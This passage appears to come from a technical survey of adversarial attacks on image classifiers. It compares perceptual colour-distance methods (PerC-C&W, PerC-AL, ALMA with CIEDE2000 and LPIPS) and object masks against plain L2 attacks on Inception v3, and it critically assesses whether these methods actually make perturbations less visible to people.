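Their rule also requires the gradients of all three colours to have the same sign, so that a pixel becomes lighter or darker with little change in hue. They judged that the results looked better than the ordinary attack's on some images and worse on others. They did not report L2 norms.

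### Perceptual colour distance

Zhao and colleagues note that attacks that hide perturbations in texture struggle with smooth areas such as sky, ground and manufactured objects, which are common in photographs. Their attack relies on some colour changes being harder to see than others. To demonstrate this, they add the same random noise of up to 15 grey levels to a plain green square, once in the green channel and once in the blue. The noise is visible only when added to the green channel.

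In a similar example, Bassett and colleagues change a pure blue background by 0.2 in one colour channel at a time, so the L2 distance is the same each time. In CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally large, the three changes measure 3, 17 and 77. An attack that measures its changes in this space can use the channel where they are least visible. In a photograph with grass, the attack shifted the change away from the dominant green and towards red and blue.

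Zhao and colleagues use CIEDE2000, which corrects CIELAB distance based on studies of human vision. Their first method, PerC-C&W, replaces the L2 term in Carlini–Wagner with the total colour distance, the square root of the sum of the squared distances over all pixels. Their second, PerC-AL, avoids the search for a penalty weight by alternating two kinds of step. It follows the gradient of the classification loss while the image keeps its original label, and reduces the colour distance once the label has changed. PerC-AL also rounds every iterate to whole grey levels, so its results are valid image files.

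The table compares PerC-C&W with plain Carlini–Wagner on Inception v3. The budget is the number of penalty weights times the number of steps per weight.

| Budget | L2, plain | L2, PerC-C&W | Colour distance, plain | Colour distance, PerC-C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.32 | 2.77 | 160 | 150 |
| 5 × 200 | 1.09 | 1.48 | 133 | 84 |
| 9 × 1,000 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 114 | 68 |

At the largest budget, PerC-C&W lowered the colour distance by 41% and lengthened the perturbation by 33%. At the smallest, it doubled the length but barely reduced the colour distance. The supplementary material by Zhao and colleagues (2020) shows a similar pattern for shorter perturbations, with the L2 norm rising from 0.41 to 0.56 as the colour distance fell from 54 to 33. DDN, a stronger attack, had an L2 norm of 0.33 and a colour distance of 48 in the same comparison. PerC-C&W's colour distance was 31% lower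 than DDN's, and its L2 norm was 70% higher.

Viewers would probably not see the difference. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), the paper that introduced ALMA, states that a CIEDE2000 distance below 1 is generally imperceptible and that one between 2 and 10 is visible at a glance. The totals cover 89,401 pixels, so a total of 114 is a root-mean-square distance of 0.38 per pixel and a total of 68 is 0.23, both well below 1. Only local peaks could be visible in either case, and the totals don't measure them.

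Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that using colour distance may bring little benefit when the perturbation is small. They recommend it mainly for high-confidence attacks, which push the image far past the decision boundary and therefore need larger changes. In their example of such an attack, the perturbation was less noticeable in smooth areas of saturated colour. The method has less room to achieve this in a grey or pale sky. In their tables, they score the attack by the same colour distance it minimises, so a better score is not independent evidence that people notice the perturbation less.

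### Learned measures and object masks

ALMA can minimise CIEDE2000 or LPIPS as well as the L1 and L2 norms. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* justifies LPIPS by earlier evidence that it agrees with human judgement better than SSIM does, but that evidence came from images that had not been optimised against LPIPS. LPIPS here uses AlexNet, so an attack that minimises it favours changes to which AlexNet responds weakly, and some of these may be visible to people. A low LPIPS score is therefore weaker evidence that a perturbation is hard to see if the attack minimised LPIPS to produce it.

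The attacks on photographs in this section and most of the networks' results date from 2019 and 2020. More recent work has not settled whether viewers notice the changes. For example, Shirian and colleagues' 2026 study of capped L1 perturbations also did not include viewers.

A mask around the most conspicuous object keeps the perturbation out of the background altogether. This is equivalent to giving every pixel outside the mask infinite weight in the weighted norm, and it lengthens the perturbation by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-b}$. The mask protects a flat sky behind a textured bird. But if the object is a white plate on a patterned cloth, the mask moves the whole change onto the flattest part of the picture and makes it stronger there. Weights based on texture would put most of the change on the cloth, but would increase the background share.
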